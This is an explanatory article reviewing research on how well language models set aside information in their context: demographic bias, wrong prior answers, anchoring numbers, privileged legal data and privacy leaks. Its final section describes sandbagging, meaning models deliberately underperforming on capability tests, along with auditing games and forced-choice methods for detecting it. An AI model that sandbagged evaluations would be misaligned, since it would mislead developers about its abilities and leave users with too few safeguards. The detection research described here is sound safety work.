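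These results suggest that the numbers for GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, both now old, may not apply to current models. But the results depend partly on how the researchers asked. Vohra and Ravikiran let models rank candidates as tied, whereas *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that models forced to choose between equally qualified candidates picked women and Black candidates more often. The newer models also usually recognized obvious tests. When the same application appeared under four names, they ranked all four equally every time, and when the researchers asked what such a request was for, 89% of answers described a test of fairness or bias.

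In other rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the comparison by also varying the candidates' qualifications, and still found no significant difference between groups. That is better evidence of fairness on average, but it doesn't show whether each applicant got the answer the model would have given with no name on the application.

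## Models told to ignore an error or a number in the prompt

When researchers told models to ignore an applicant's race or gender, that information stayed in the context, which matters because of how models process text.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and stores each one as a list of numbers. A step called attention then passes information between tokens. To update one token, the model scores how relevant every token it can see is to that one, and converts the scores into weights. Candussio (2026), in *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness*, gives the formula:

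weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all visible tokens)

The updated token mixes information from all the visible tokens in proportion to their weights. Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and −3 get weights of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. A very low score makes a weight tiny but never zero, because e raised to any power is positive. The model repeats this step many times before it produces a word.

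Telling a model to ignore a paragraph adds tokens to the context but leaves the paragraph there. If the model has been trained to follow such instructions, it can give the paragraph very little weight. But its representations of any text between the paragraph and the instruction already contain some information from the paragraph.

This makes leakage possible but doesn't show how large it is. A weight of 0.5% may not change any word of the answer, so researchers have to compare answers to measure the effect. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked twelve models to judge pieces of code, online comments and meals, either in a new conversation or after a run of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts on other items. The earlier verdicts moved the chance of a "no" by about five percentage points on average. They had roughly twice as much effect on items where the model's answers already varied, and five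 earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Nobody told the models to ignore the earlier verdicts, so these results show leakage without an instruction to disregard.

### A wrong solution left in the context

Mistakes in the prompt can have a much larger effect. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models problems from eight sets: four mathematics competitions, graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, code puzzles and the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. The researchers kept only problems that strong open models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each model tried the problems once with nothing else in the context, and once after receiving another attempt that had reached a wrong answer, with instructions to check that attempt before writing its own solution.

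A wrong attempt typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On the four competitions, gpt-oss-20b's average accuracy fell the most, from 51% to 18%. The researchers tested the leading commercial models only on the competitions, where GPT-5 fell from 86% to 83% and Gemini 3 Pro from 96% to 94%. Those averages cover sixty problems, and Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly all of them with or without the wrong attempt, so they are weak evidence of how much a wrong attempt would lower its accuracy on harder work.

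Cheng and colleagues then gave six of the open models a prompt that repeatedly described the attempt as incorrect and told them not to copy its answer. The table shows the results for the Game of 24, which had the most problems.

| Model | No attempt in context | Wrong attempt | Wrong attempt, labelled wrong | Remaining effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.3% | 56.9% | 62.6% | 0.7 |
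| gpt-oss-20b | 78.3% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 0.1 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5% | 56.7% | 74.1% | 0.2 |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4% | 46.0% | 69.4% | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 60.5% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 48.9% | 0.6 |

The label helped every model, but all still did worse than they had with no wrong attempt in their context. On the competition problems, however, the label made gpt-oss-120b less accurate. Its average accuracy was 61% with no attempt, 47% with a wrong one and 31% with a wrong one labelled as wrong. The label therefore roughly doubled the loss in accuracy, a remaining effect of about 2. The researchers don't explain why.

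On the general-knowledge questions, by contrast, five of the six models did better with an attempt labelled as wrong than with no attempt. These questions are multiple-choice, so learning that one answer is wrong leaves fewer options. The models were probably using the label as a clue rather than disregarding the attempt.

The prompt also allowed models to reuse "sound ideas" from the attempt, so it wasn't purely an instruction to disregard. That permission can't fully explain the attempt's influence. Cheng and colleagues removed the permission in the version without the label, and in the Game of 24 the structure of the models' arithmetic still resembled the wrong attempt more than that of solutions written from scratch did.

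People also keep relying on information after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) cites a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert on how misinformation in memory affects later inferences. The false gossip about a teaching assistant is another example. It kept 45% of its effect after the accomplice corrected it, which is within the range in the table. That similarity doesn't show a common cause, because people work from memory, while the model still has the whole wrong attempt in its context.

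### Reacting too strongly to a retraction

Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose whichever of three candidates had priority or, if none did, the one with the highest score. Candidate B had priority, and the models chose B almost every time. The researchers then withdrew B's priority and asked again.

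When another candidate had the highest score, the models correctly switched 93.1% of the time. When B had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they stayed with B only 46.7% of the time. They often treated the withdrawal of the priority as a reason to reject B, and some may also have taken a repeated question as a hint that their first answer was wrong. A researcher who ran only the first version would conclude that the models had disregarded the withdrawn priority almost perfectly.

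Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer 91% of the time, but Qwen3-14B did so only 17% of the time. Letting the models write a brief reason first raised the average from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions helped much less. Across four kinds of task, telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should have stayed the same, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Extra training on a task raised accuracy on that task by 32 to 53 points, but training on the candidate problem improved the other tasks by only 2 to 6 points. The models may have learned the answer to one kind of puzzle more than a general ability to set evidence aside.

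### A number from an expert

The effect of settlement demands on judges' awards is an example of anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) describes the classic experiment, in which people saw a roulette wheel stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates.

Researchers measure the effect with an anchoring index:

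anchoring index = (typical estimate after the high number − typical estimate after the low number) / (high number − low number)

An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means that estimates moved by as much as the number did.

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether an instruction could reduce anchoring. They used questions from a prediction game, such as the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon. The prompt gave the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and then one player's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered twelve such questions, thirty times with each prediction. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the prediction came from an expert and asking the model to ignore it.

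The instruction had almost no effect. In the Ottawa question, the two predictions were 16 degrees apart. GPT-4's average answers were 12.7 degrees apart without the instruction and 13.9 degrees apart with it. The remaining effect, which is the gap between answers with the instruction divided by the gap without it, is therefore 1.1. Across the twelve questions, the median remaining effect is about 1 for both models, and the individual values range from about 0.5 to 2.7.

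The instruction was a poor one because it gave no reason to ignore the prediction, and describing the source as an expert may have made the prediction seem more credible. Lou and Sun had better results when they showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. If one was above its original answer and the other below, it gave nearly the same answer as it had with neither. When both were on the same side, its answer usually stayed well away from the original. This method balances one influence against another, so it requires knowing whether the first one raises or lowers the answer.

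### When a model should use the number

Being influenced by a number isn't always a mistake. If someone has a rough estimate and then hears another, the sensible response is usually to combine them. Assuming that the two estimates have independent errors and neither is systematically too high or too low, the best weight for the new number is:

weight on the hint = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (hint's error)²)

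Here "error" means the typical size of a mistake. Someone who already knows the answer should give the hint no weight, someone whose guess is about as reliable as the hint should average the two, and someone who knows nothing should rely almost entirely on the hint. For a person who follows this rule, the anchoring index equals the weight on the hint. A number from a roulette wheel should get no weight in any of these cases, because it has nothing to do with the question.

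Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that a number in the prompt had either almost no effect on gpt-oss-120b's answers or almost complete control over them, depending on the type of question. The model's median anchoring index was 0.000 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, such as facts about imaginary commodities. People typically score about 0.49. As Bose points out, the number was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, so using it was arguably rational. Questions to which the model partly knows the answer would better test whether it gives the number too much weight.

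To separate reasonable from unreasonable anchoring, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, described the same numbers either as the output of a random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. For the random numbers, the small model Qwen3-8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95, meaning it followed them almost completely. The index was about 0.04 for gpt-oss-120b and also small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The larger models may have been less affected because they knew more of the answers. GPT-6.1 Sol knew so many in a preliminary test that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for it.

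Neither Bose nor Jhang told models to ignore the numbers. When a user tells a model to ignore a number, the model should give it no weight even if it is useful, just as a juror should give no weight to a clear recording that the judge has excluded. A model that resists random numbers very well may therefore still fail to ignore a good estimate. Lou and Sun tested whether models could ignore a good estimate, but only in models that are now old.

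### An outcome the model should set aside

Jhang tested an instruction to ignore the outcome of an event. The experiment used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, they were told which outcome had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand. Some versions of that question included an instruction to set the outcome aside and others didn't, so the experiment can separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of asking about the past.

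With the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at both low and high effort) gave slightly lower probabilities than when they were not told the outcome. Hindsight bias would have raised the probabilities, so this looks like overcorrection. Removing the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and Flash's at high effort by 0.9. Both changes were smaller than five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest difference that mattered.

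With the instruction, Flash at high effort gave estimates more than 2.4 points below the original ones. Adding back 0.9 points still leaves them below the original ones, so Flash showed no hindsight bias even without the instruction. The instruction therefore had no influence to remove, as with the old conviction in the study by Sandberg and colleagues.

These results are much better than those for forecasting models told to forget recent history. One reason may be that the question itself asked for an estimate from before the event, which already suggests leaving the outcome out. The situations were also simple. An outcome that changes how the model interprets many other facts could be harder to set aside.

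### Rewriting the context first

A developer can have a model remove part of its context before answering, instead of telling it to ignore that part. *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023) proposed having the model first rewrite the context to leave out irrelevant material that might harm the answer, then answer from the rewritten version alone.

The second step gives the model a context without the forbidden text, like the blinded copy in Christian and Mazor's experiment. The first step is the weak point because the model doing the rewriting has seen the forbidden text. It may leave some of it in, as GPT-4.1 did with gendered pronouns, or let the original influence the new version.

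Cheng and colleagues later tested two versions of the idea on wrong solutions. In one, the model revised the wrong solution. In the other, it planned its own approach and then kept only the steps of the wrong solution that seemed correct and useful. The table gives the average accuracy of the six open models.

| What the model had when it answered | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | Code puzzles |
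|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 59% | 55% | 69% |
| A wrong attempt | 49% | 29% | 52% |
| A revised attempt | 59% | 36% | 62% |
| A filtered attempt | 58% | 54% | 61% |

Both methods clearly helped. On the science questions, filtering removed nearly all the harm on average, while revision removed only about a quarter, perhaps because the model carried the original mistake into its revision. But filtering began with a fresh plan, so some of its success may have come from tackling the problem again. Both methods also at least doubled the amount of computing. If the developer already knows that the attempt is wrong, deleting it gives the results in the first row without extra computing. Rewriting makes more sense when the context also contains something the model needs.

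Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to start from scratch whenever it found a mistake in an attempt. This raised its accuracy on all four competitions when it was given a wrong attempt, though not to the level it reached when given only the problem. The trained model also made less use of correct attempts.

### Models as jurors

Some lawyers have begun using language models as practice juries. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) built a test called JuryBench from 500 invented American criminal cases and had 20 models play jurors with different backgrounds and political views. The models made 432,000 decisions. Wu compared verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant, such as an account of self-defence or an expression of remorse.

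The statement left the verdict unchanged between 68% and 86% of the time, depending on the model. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, by at most 0.6 points on a severity scale from 0 to 15. Wu compares the unchanged verdicts to research suggesting that most human jurors stick to their first impressions. The comparison is loose because the models decided each case separately with and without the statement, so they had no earlier verdict to stick to or revise. A model may also sometimes give a different verdict when it reads the same case twice, which could account for some of the changes.

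JuryBench therefore measures how admissible evidence affects simulated jurors, not whether they obey a judge. No published experiment appears to give language models inadmissible evidence along with a judge's instruction to disregard it. The closest experiments are those on race, later events, errors and numbers, but none of them requires a verdict.

Such a test would be easy to run, but reusing a famous case could spoil it. Bose also gave models a version of another experiment by Solomon Asch, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120b never gave the group's answer when the prompt described a routine group task, but it did 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, often after stating the correct answer in its explanation. A model trained on descriptions of Kassin and Sommers's wiretap study might likewise reproduce the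 published result, so researchers should write a new case and not mention the psychology research in the prompt.

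## Confidential and privileged data in a model's context

A model that fails to ignore a wrong solution or a useless number gives the user a worse answer. Failing to ignore confidential information can also harm someone outside the conversation, because the model may reveal the information or use it without revealing it. Under the American rules for federal civil cases, a lawyer who learns that the other side claims privilege over a document it handed over by mistake may not disclose or use the document until the claim is settled.

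An AI assistant can obey a duty not to disclose information while breaking a duty not to use it. Suppose a law firm is defending a supplier against a customer's lawsuit. The customer's lawyer accidentally sends the firm an email saying his client would accept $400,000 to settle. The email ends up in the context of the firm's AI assistant, along with an instruction to disregard it. A partner then asks what the case is likely to settle for. The answer doesn't mention the email, so it discloses nothing, but the estimate may be lower than it would have been without the email.

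A single answer can't show whether this has happened, because a model's estimates vary from one run to the next. The firm would have to ask the same question many times in separate conversations. It might get results like these invented ones, where the standard deviation is roughly how far a typical estimate is from the average.

| What the model received | Runs | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
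|---|---|---|---|
| No email | 200 | $620,000 | $90,000 |
| Email, no instruction | 200 | $460,000 | $50,000 |
| Email, instruction to disregard it | 200 | $540,000 | $60,000 |

Even with the instruction, the email lowered the average estimate by $80,000, with a margin of error of about $15,000. That is half of the $160,000 effect it had without the instruction. But an estimate of $540,000 is less than one standard deviation below the average without the email, so nobody reading that estimate alone would find it suspicious.

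The spread of the estimates matters too. If the email had named $620,000, the average might not have moved, but the estimates would probably have clustered more tightly around that figure because the model would still have been using the email.

### How courts and law firms separate people

Courts and law firms often deal with this problem by keeping the person who has seen the information away from the decision. When two sides dispute whether a document is privileged, someone has to read it to decide. The judge in charge of the case can read it, or can assign it to another judge or a special master, usually an outside lawyer appointed by the court. In experiments by Wistrich and colleagues, a privileged tape influenced even judges who had excluded it, which is a reason to have someone other than the judge deciding the case read the document.

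Criminal investigators face the problem on a larger scale. If they search a lawyer's office, they may seize thousands of privileged messages along with the evidence they want. Prosecutors often set up a filter team of government lawyers and agents who are not working on the case. The team reads the files first and passes on only what it considers unprivileged.

Some appeals courts distrust this arrangement. In a 2006 case about grand jury subpoenas, the Sixth Circuit worried that a government team might take too narrow a view of privilege and would make mistakes. It pointed to the prosecution of Manuel Noriega, in which a filter team had given investigators recordings of Noriega's conversations with his lawyers.

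In 2019 the Fourth Circuit objected to a filter team reviewing files from a Baltimore law firm. It said that deciding what is privileged is a court's job, and that a magistrate judge had given it to prosecutors without first hearing from the firm. Most of the seized emails had nothing to do with the client under investigation. Two years later, the Eleventh Circuit accepted a procedure that let the people claiming privilege review the files first.

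Law firms use screens for a similar purpose. When a lawyer joins a firm that is opposing one of her former clients, the firm may be able to keep the case by barring her from working on it, seeing its files or discussing it with colleagues. She still knows her former client's secrets, but she takes no part in the decisions they could affect. Some states don't accept a screen without the former client's consent.

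The doubts about filter teams also apply to software that removes confidential material before it reaches a model. Someone has to decide what to remove, the filter will sometimes miss confidential text, and a company that profits from using the data may not be the best judge of what to withhold.

### How often models reveal what they should withhold

Most privacy tests for language models measure disclosure. Many rely on contextual integrity, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person gave it. For example, a patient's blood pressure belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser.

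In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with about 147 personal facts each. They put all of one person's facts in a model's context and asked the model to write messages to recipients such as a landlord or a loan officer. They counted a fact as leaked if the model revealed it where it didn't belong in any task, on any of five attempts. By this measure, GPT-4o leaked 15% of the facts, GPT-5 25% and Qwen-3 32B 69%.

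The measure is strict because a single leak in hundreds of messages counts. If a model had a 0.1% chance of leaking a fact in each message, it would leak that fact at least once in 200 messages about 18% of the time. But a user who relies on an assistant every day faces this kind of cumulative risk. GPT-5's rate was only 0.1% after one task and one attempt.

GPT-5 had also labeled which facts were appropriate for each task. It answered as people with three attitudes to privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. So GPT-5 often broke norms that it could apply when asked about them directly. The standard prompt partly explains this, since it told models to consider the stored facts when writing and didn't mention privacy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed.

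Explicit privacy rules reduced disclosure but did not eliminate it in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Five models prepared a product offer with a customer's age, gender, income and occupation in their context, often alongside a memo claiming that the offer had to include those details. With no privacy rule in the prompt, models copied at least one detail in 67% of sessions. A general request to share as little as possible lowered this to 60%, and a ban on the four details lowered it to 47%. Adding that the ban overrode any memo lowered it to 27%. Under this strictest rule, the two DeepSeek models copied no details in 12 sessions, while the three Claude models copied at least one in 8 of 18.

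Training a model to protect private information may work better than instructing it to. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that training cut a small Qwen model's leak rate after 48 tasks from about 26% to below 5% on the *CIMemories* benchmark. But *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can lead it to volunteer private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

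### Private data in visible reasoning

Models are much worse at keeping private data out of their visible reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) asked models whether to share particular facts about invented users, for example when booking a restaurant. They told eight reasoning models to write placeholders such as "<age>" in their reasoning instead of the real values. Seven used a placeholder in at most about 1% of their texts, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Real private data appeared in 19% to 78% of the texts, depending on the model.

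The usual cause was that the model began by recalling the information a question asked about, such as the user's age. Making three of the models reason six times as long made their final answers more cautious but put more private data in their reasoning.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested four families of models and found that the problem had persisted, with 3–49% of complete replies containing protected data in the reasoning but not in the answer. Telling the models not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

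If a model mentions a privileged email in its reasoning, whether that counts as disclosure depends on who can read the reasoning. The mention doesn't prove that the model used the email, either. A model that writes "the email says $400,000, but I may not consider it" could be like a juror reminding the others of the judge's instruction. But the email may still have lowered the model's estimate, so the firm would have to compare estimates made with and without it.

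### Use without disclosure

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of use without disclosure. The researchers gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models ordinary tasks, such as listing numbers, and trained a separate small model to guess the secret from the answers.

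In the best conditions, the small model correctly guessed every two-digit secret it was tested on for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It guessed 82% of Claude's four-digit secrets and 44% of Gemini's, while a random guess would be right once in 10,000 attempts. Two of the eight models leaked no information about secrets of four or more digits.

The leak probably happened because the models overcorrected and avoided the secret. A model that hasn't been shown the number 37 will sometimes include it in a list of two-digit numbers, but a model told to protect 37 almost never does, and over many lists the number's absence becomes noticeable. The researchers couldn't recover other numbers in the context that the model hadn't been told to protect, so the instruction itself seems to have caused the leak.

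More forceful instructions made the problem worse for Claude Opus 4.6. The small model guessed 64% of the digits correctly when the confidentiality policy was long and emphatic, but only 5%, no better than chance, when it was a single terse sentence. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, but Gemini leaked heavily whatever the wording. Open-ended writing tasks revealed almost nothing about the number, so this leak mainly affects answers that resemble the secret, which might include a settlement estimate.

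In a second experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ordinary messages with a random selection of personal facts about one invented user in its context. A classifier trained to detect which facts had been in the context flagged 64% of those that were present and 32% of those that weren't. A language model that checked only for explicit statements flagged 8% and 2%. Some facts therefore influenced the messages without being stated in them. But some may have been relevant to the task, in which case using them wasn't necessarily wrong.

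Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five open models to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Adding an irrelevant review of a worse product's packaging or appearance made the models 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to choose that product, and critical reviews had nearly as large an effect as favorable ones. Confidential text that has nothing to do with a decision could have a similar effect.

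In a separate test, models chose between a more and a less cautious action after reading about failures elsewhere. A reminder to read critically reduced the influence of these stories by about 37%. But the reminder also made models more cautious when they had no story to read, which accounted for some of the apparent improvement. The law firm would face the same problem, and could check for it by giving the model the same instruction with a harmless email.

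Not every test has found hidden influence. Dong and colleagues also changed only the customer's income, and compared fields such as the product tier that two DeepSeek models recommended. Nearly all the pairs of answers with different incomes differed somewhere, but a model's answers also vary when the income stays the same. After accounting for that variation, the researchers found no effect of income on the fields they had chosen. With only 60 answers, they could have missed a moderate effect.

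### What each design guarantees

| Design | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to disregard | None, though it often reduces leaks | It needs testing, and the model may withhold things the user needs |
| Redaction | The deleted text can't affect the answer, but remaining clues can | Someone has to read the text first |
| Access control outside the model | Withheld records can't affect the answer | Someone has to label the records and write the rules |
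| Separate instances | Each copy can use only what it receives | More calls to the model, and needed facts may not arrive |

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) formalizes the guarantee that access control provides. Suppose two archives contain the same authorized records and differ only in their forbidden ones. If a program outside the model passes on only the authorized records, the model receives the same input from either archive. Its answers must therefore have the same averages and spread, so the remaining effect of the forbidden records is 0.

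No instruction offers this guarantee, but the guarantee is only as good as the program's rules. If the firm withholds the privileged email but lets through a colleague's memo summarizing it, the model can still use what the email said. The separation also has to happen before the text reaches the model. Zheng and colleagues found that presenting a passage as tool output rather than as part of the user's message did not reliably remove its influence.

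The best evidence on drawbacks is for separate instances. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) introduced 265 workplace tasks, such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient, in which each employee knew different things. It compared one agent that held everyone's information with a group of agents that each held one employee's information and had to ask the others for more. All the agents had strict privacy instructions.

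| Average of eight models | One agent with everything | One agent per employee |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts shared | 37% | 19% |
| Needed facts gathered | 96% | 57% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 72% | 53% |

Separation halved the leaks, but it also cut the sharing of needed facts by about two fifths, so much of the improvement came from sharing less of everything. Better models used separation more effectively. With Claude Fable 5.1, leaks fell from 40% to 11%, while the sharing of needed facts fell only from 99% to 68%.

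A shared memory can undo the separation. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol's agents a shared memory as well as private notes, the agents gathered more of what they needed, but the share of restricted facts that reached the wrong employee rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instruction. A law firm would have the same problem if it screened off a lawyer but left her notes in a shared folder.

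Filtering a single agent's output was a compromise that used fewer resources. Without a filter, GPT-5.6 Sol shared 25% of the inappropriate facts and gathered 97% of the needed ones. With the better of two filters, it shared about 6% of the inappropriate facts and gathered about 78% of the needed ones. Such a filter limits disclosure but can't undo any influence the facts have already had on the agent's reasoning.

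A blinded copy of the model would suit the settlement estimate because it could answer from the case file without the email. Blinded copies worked well for decisions involving race and gender. Zheng and colleagues also suggest making the final decision in a fresh context, though they haven't tested it.

### When the model needs the data

Many tasks require a model to use information without revealing it, so deleting the information would make them impossible. In one test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent sells a used car with an asking price of $15,000. The owner will accept $12,000 but doesn't want the buyer to know. The agent needs the lower figure to decide which offers to take, but its decisions may reveal that figure. A buyer who sees the agent reject $11,900 and accept $12,000 can infer the owner's minimum.

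Instructions can work well when a model only has to avoid revealing information. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) simulated users talking to a support agent that remembered earlier conversations. The memory improved the agent's replies, but the agent also repeated or assumed personal details, which users then confirmed. Telling it not to state or assume such details reduced leaks to about the level of an agent without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. Filtering or anonymizing the conversations lost much of that improvement. The instruction still let the agent use what it remembered, so the result is little evidence of whether a model can obey an instruction not to use information.

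Developers also need to word their instructions carefully. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), when the prompt said nothing about sharing, models revealed personal details in 38% of tasks where those details were irrelevant. When the prompt allowed models to share specific details "where relevant", the rate rose to 75%. A model given permission to share within a limit may share and neglect the limit.

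Sometimes a developer can divide the task so that only one instance needs the sensitive facts. To schedule a meeting, an agent with access to an employee's calendar can report that she is busy from ten to eleven without mentioning her medical appointment. In one of their scheduling and staffing tasks, Gupta and colleagues found that supplying such cleaned-up facts, with a note on what was private, substantially reduced leaks. But they had prepared the facts themselves, and in practice someone has to decide which facts the next instance needs. The privileged email is simpler to handle, because none of it can legitimately be used in the settlement estimate and the firm can delete it all.

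## Tests for models that hide what they can do

The law firm wants its assistant to answer as though the email didn't exist. But someone testing a model for dangerous skills benefits if knowledge the model pretends not to have still affects its answers, because the tester may then be able to detect the pretense.

Sandbagging means deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. Developers test new models for dangerous skills and use the results to decide what safeguards each one needs. A low score normally means the model can't do the task, but if the model is sandbagging, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers could cause sandbagging by accident. For instance, training that penalises only open refusals might teach a model to do a task badly instead of refusing it. A malicious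 developer could also train a model to fail.

To practice detecting sandbagging, researchers need models they know are hiding something. The easiest way to make one is to tell an ordinary model to perform like a weaker one, which requires it to bracket what it knows. If the model can't do this fully, it will perform differently from a model that is actually weaker, and a method that detects its pretense may miss a model that pretends better.

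Behavioral tests also rely on bracketing, because they predict what a model will do in real use only if it acts the same way during the test. A developer can write "treat this as real" in the prompt, but the model may still believe it is being tested.

### People who claim to have forgotten

Psychologists face a similar problem with people who may be faking memory loss. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a test for defendants who say they can't remember a crime. The examiner uses police reports and other testimony to write questions, each with a correct answer and a false but plausible one, so a defendant who remembers nothing has to guess.

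On 50 questions with two options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and a score of 15 or lower occurs by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Such a score suggests that the defendant recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. For example, someone who recognises 20 right answers, avoids them all and guesses on the other 30 questions will score about 15. The blinded baseline is 25 and an honest person with a full memory would score 50, so a score of 15 gives a remaining effect of −0.4. The negative value means that the defendant has overcorrected, as Claude did when told to protect a secret number.

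This reasoning depends on both options looking equally plausible to someone who wasn't there. If the false answers sound more likely, a person with real amnesia could also score well below 25. The examiner can check this by giving the questions to people who know nothing about the crime.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies, such tests catch 40–60% of people who are faking and correctly clear about 95% of those who aren't. Nearly half of fakers say they mixed right and wrong answers. This can produce a score close to 25, so such a score is no evidence of honesty.

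Even the low rate of false alarms can be a problem when few people are faking. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people are faking, and the test catches half of them. It will also wrongly flag 45 of the 900 honest people, so nearly half of the 95 people it flags will be honest. A stricter cutoff, such as 15 out of 50, would produce far fewer false alarms but catch fewer fakers.

Orthey and colleagues looked for other signs of faking in 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and said they had mixed right and wrong answers. People trying to look random tend to switch between the two too often, about 60% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance. In one version of the test, this switching separated the students from simulated guessers with an AUROC of 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a random faker looks more suspicious than a random genuine case, so 0.5 is no better than chance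 and 1 is perfect. In a second version, switching did not separate them significantly better than chance.

Another approach works because people who fake memory loss imagine it to be worse than it is. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* describes the Test of Memory Malingering, in which a person sees 50 simple drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Patients with real brain disorders do quite well, so examiners treat a score below 45 in the later rounds as a sign of faking.

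### Small models told to do badly

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the forced-choice method on three small language models. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, first normally and then with an instruction to underperform as if it were "a much weaker model". Each question had ten options, so guessing would get 10% right.

Avoidance is harder to detect when questions have more options. On 50 questions with ten options each, guessing gives only five right answers on average, and even a score of zero occurs by chance about 0.5% of the time. With 500 such questions, a score of 6% or lower would be strong evidence of avoidance.

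None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%. The table shows the economics scores, including those from a separate instruction to pick the answer least likely to be correct.

| Model | Normal instruction | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
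| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when told exactly how, but they mostly did not follow the vaguer request to do badly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about whether the test would catch a model that was deliberately failing.

Llama did follow the request, but it chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time, whatever the question. On physics questions where the fifth option was correct, its score rose by 33 percentage points when it was told to underperform. An examiner could easily notice this pattern, which a model that really didn't know the answers might not produce. Cacioli had no blinded baseline, which here would be a weaker model's answers. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), again found that Llama favoured certain positions, but warned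 that a more sophisticated model might underperform without showing this pattern.

Examiners can also check which questions a model gets wrong. A student who fails easy questions and passes hard ones looks suspicious even if the total score is ordinary. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied a statistical version of this check, set to flag 10% of honest models by mistake. The check caught models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed on all questions. Comparing a model's overall score with an honest baseline can reveal the second kind, but examiners may not have one for a new model.

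### Five models, two of them sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a more demanding trial. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the team confirm that these two could still do the tasks. The other three models were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

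The second team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 hours, during which it could also train the models. The table gives the team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Actually sandbagging | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
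| Oak | Yes, on one security task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

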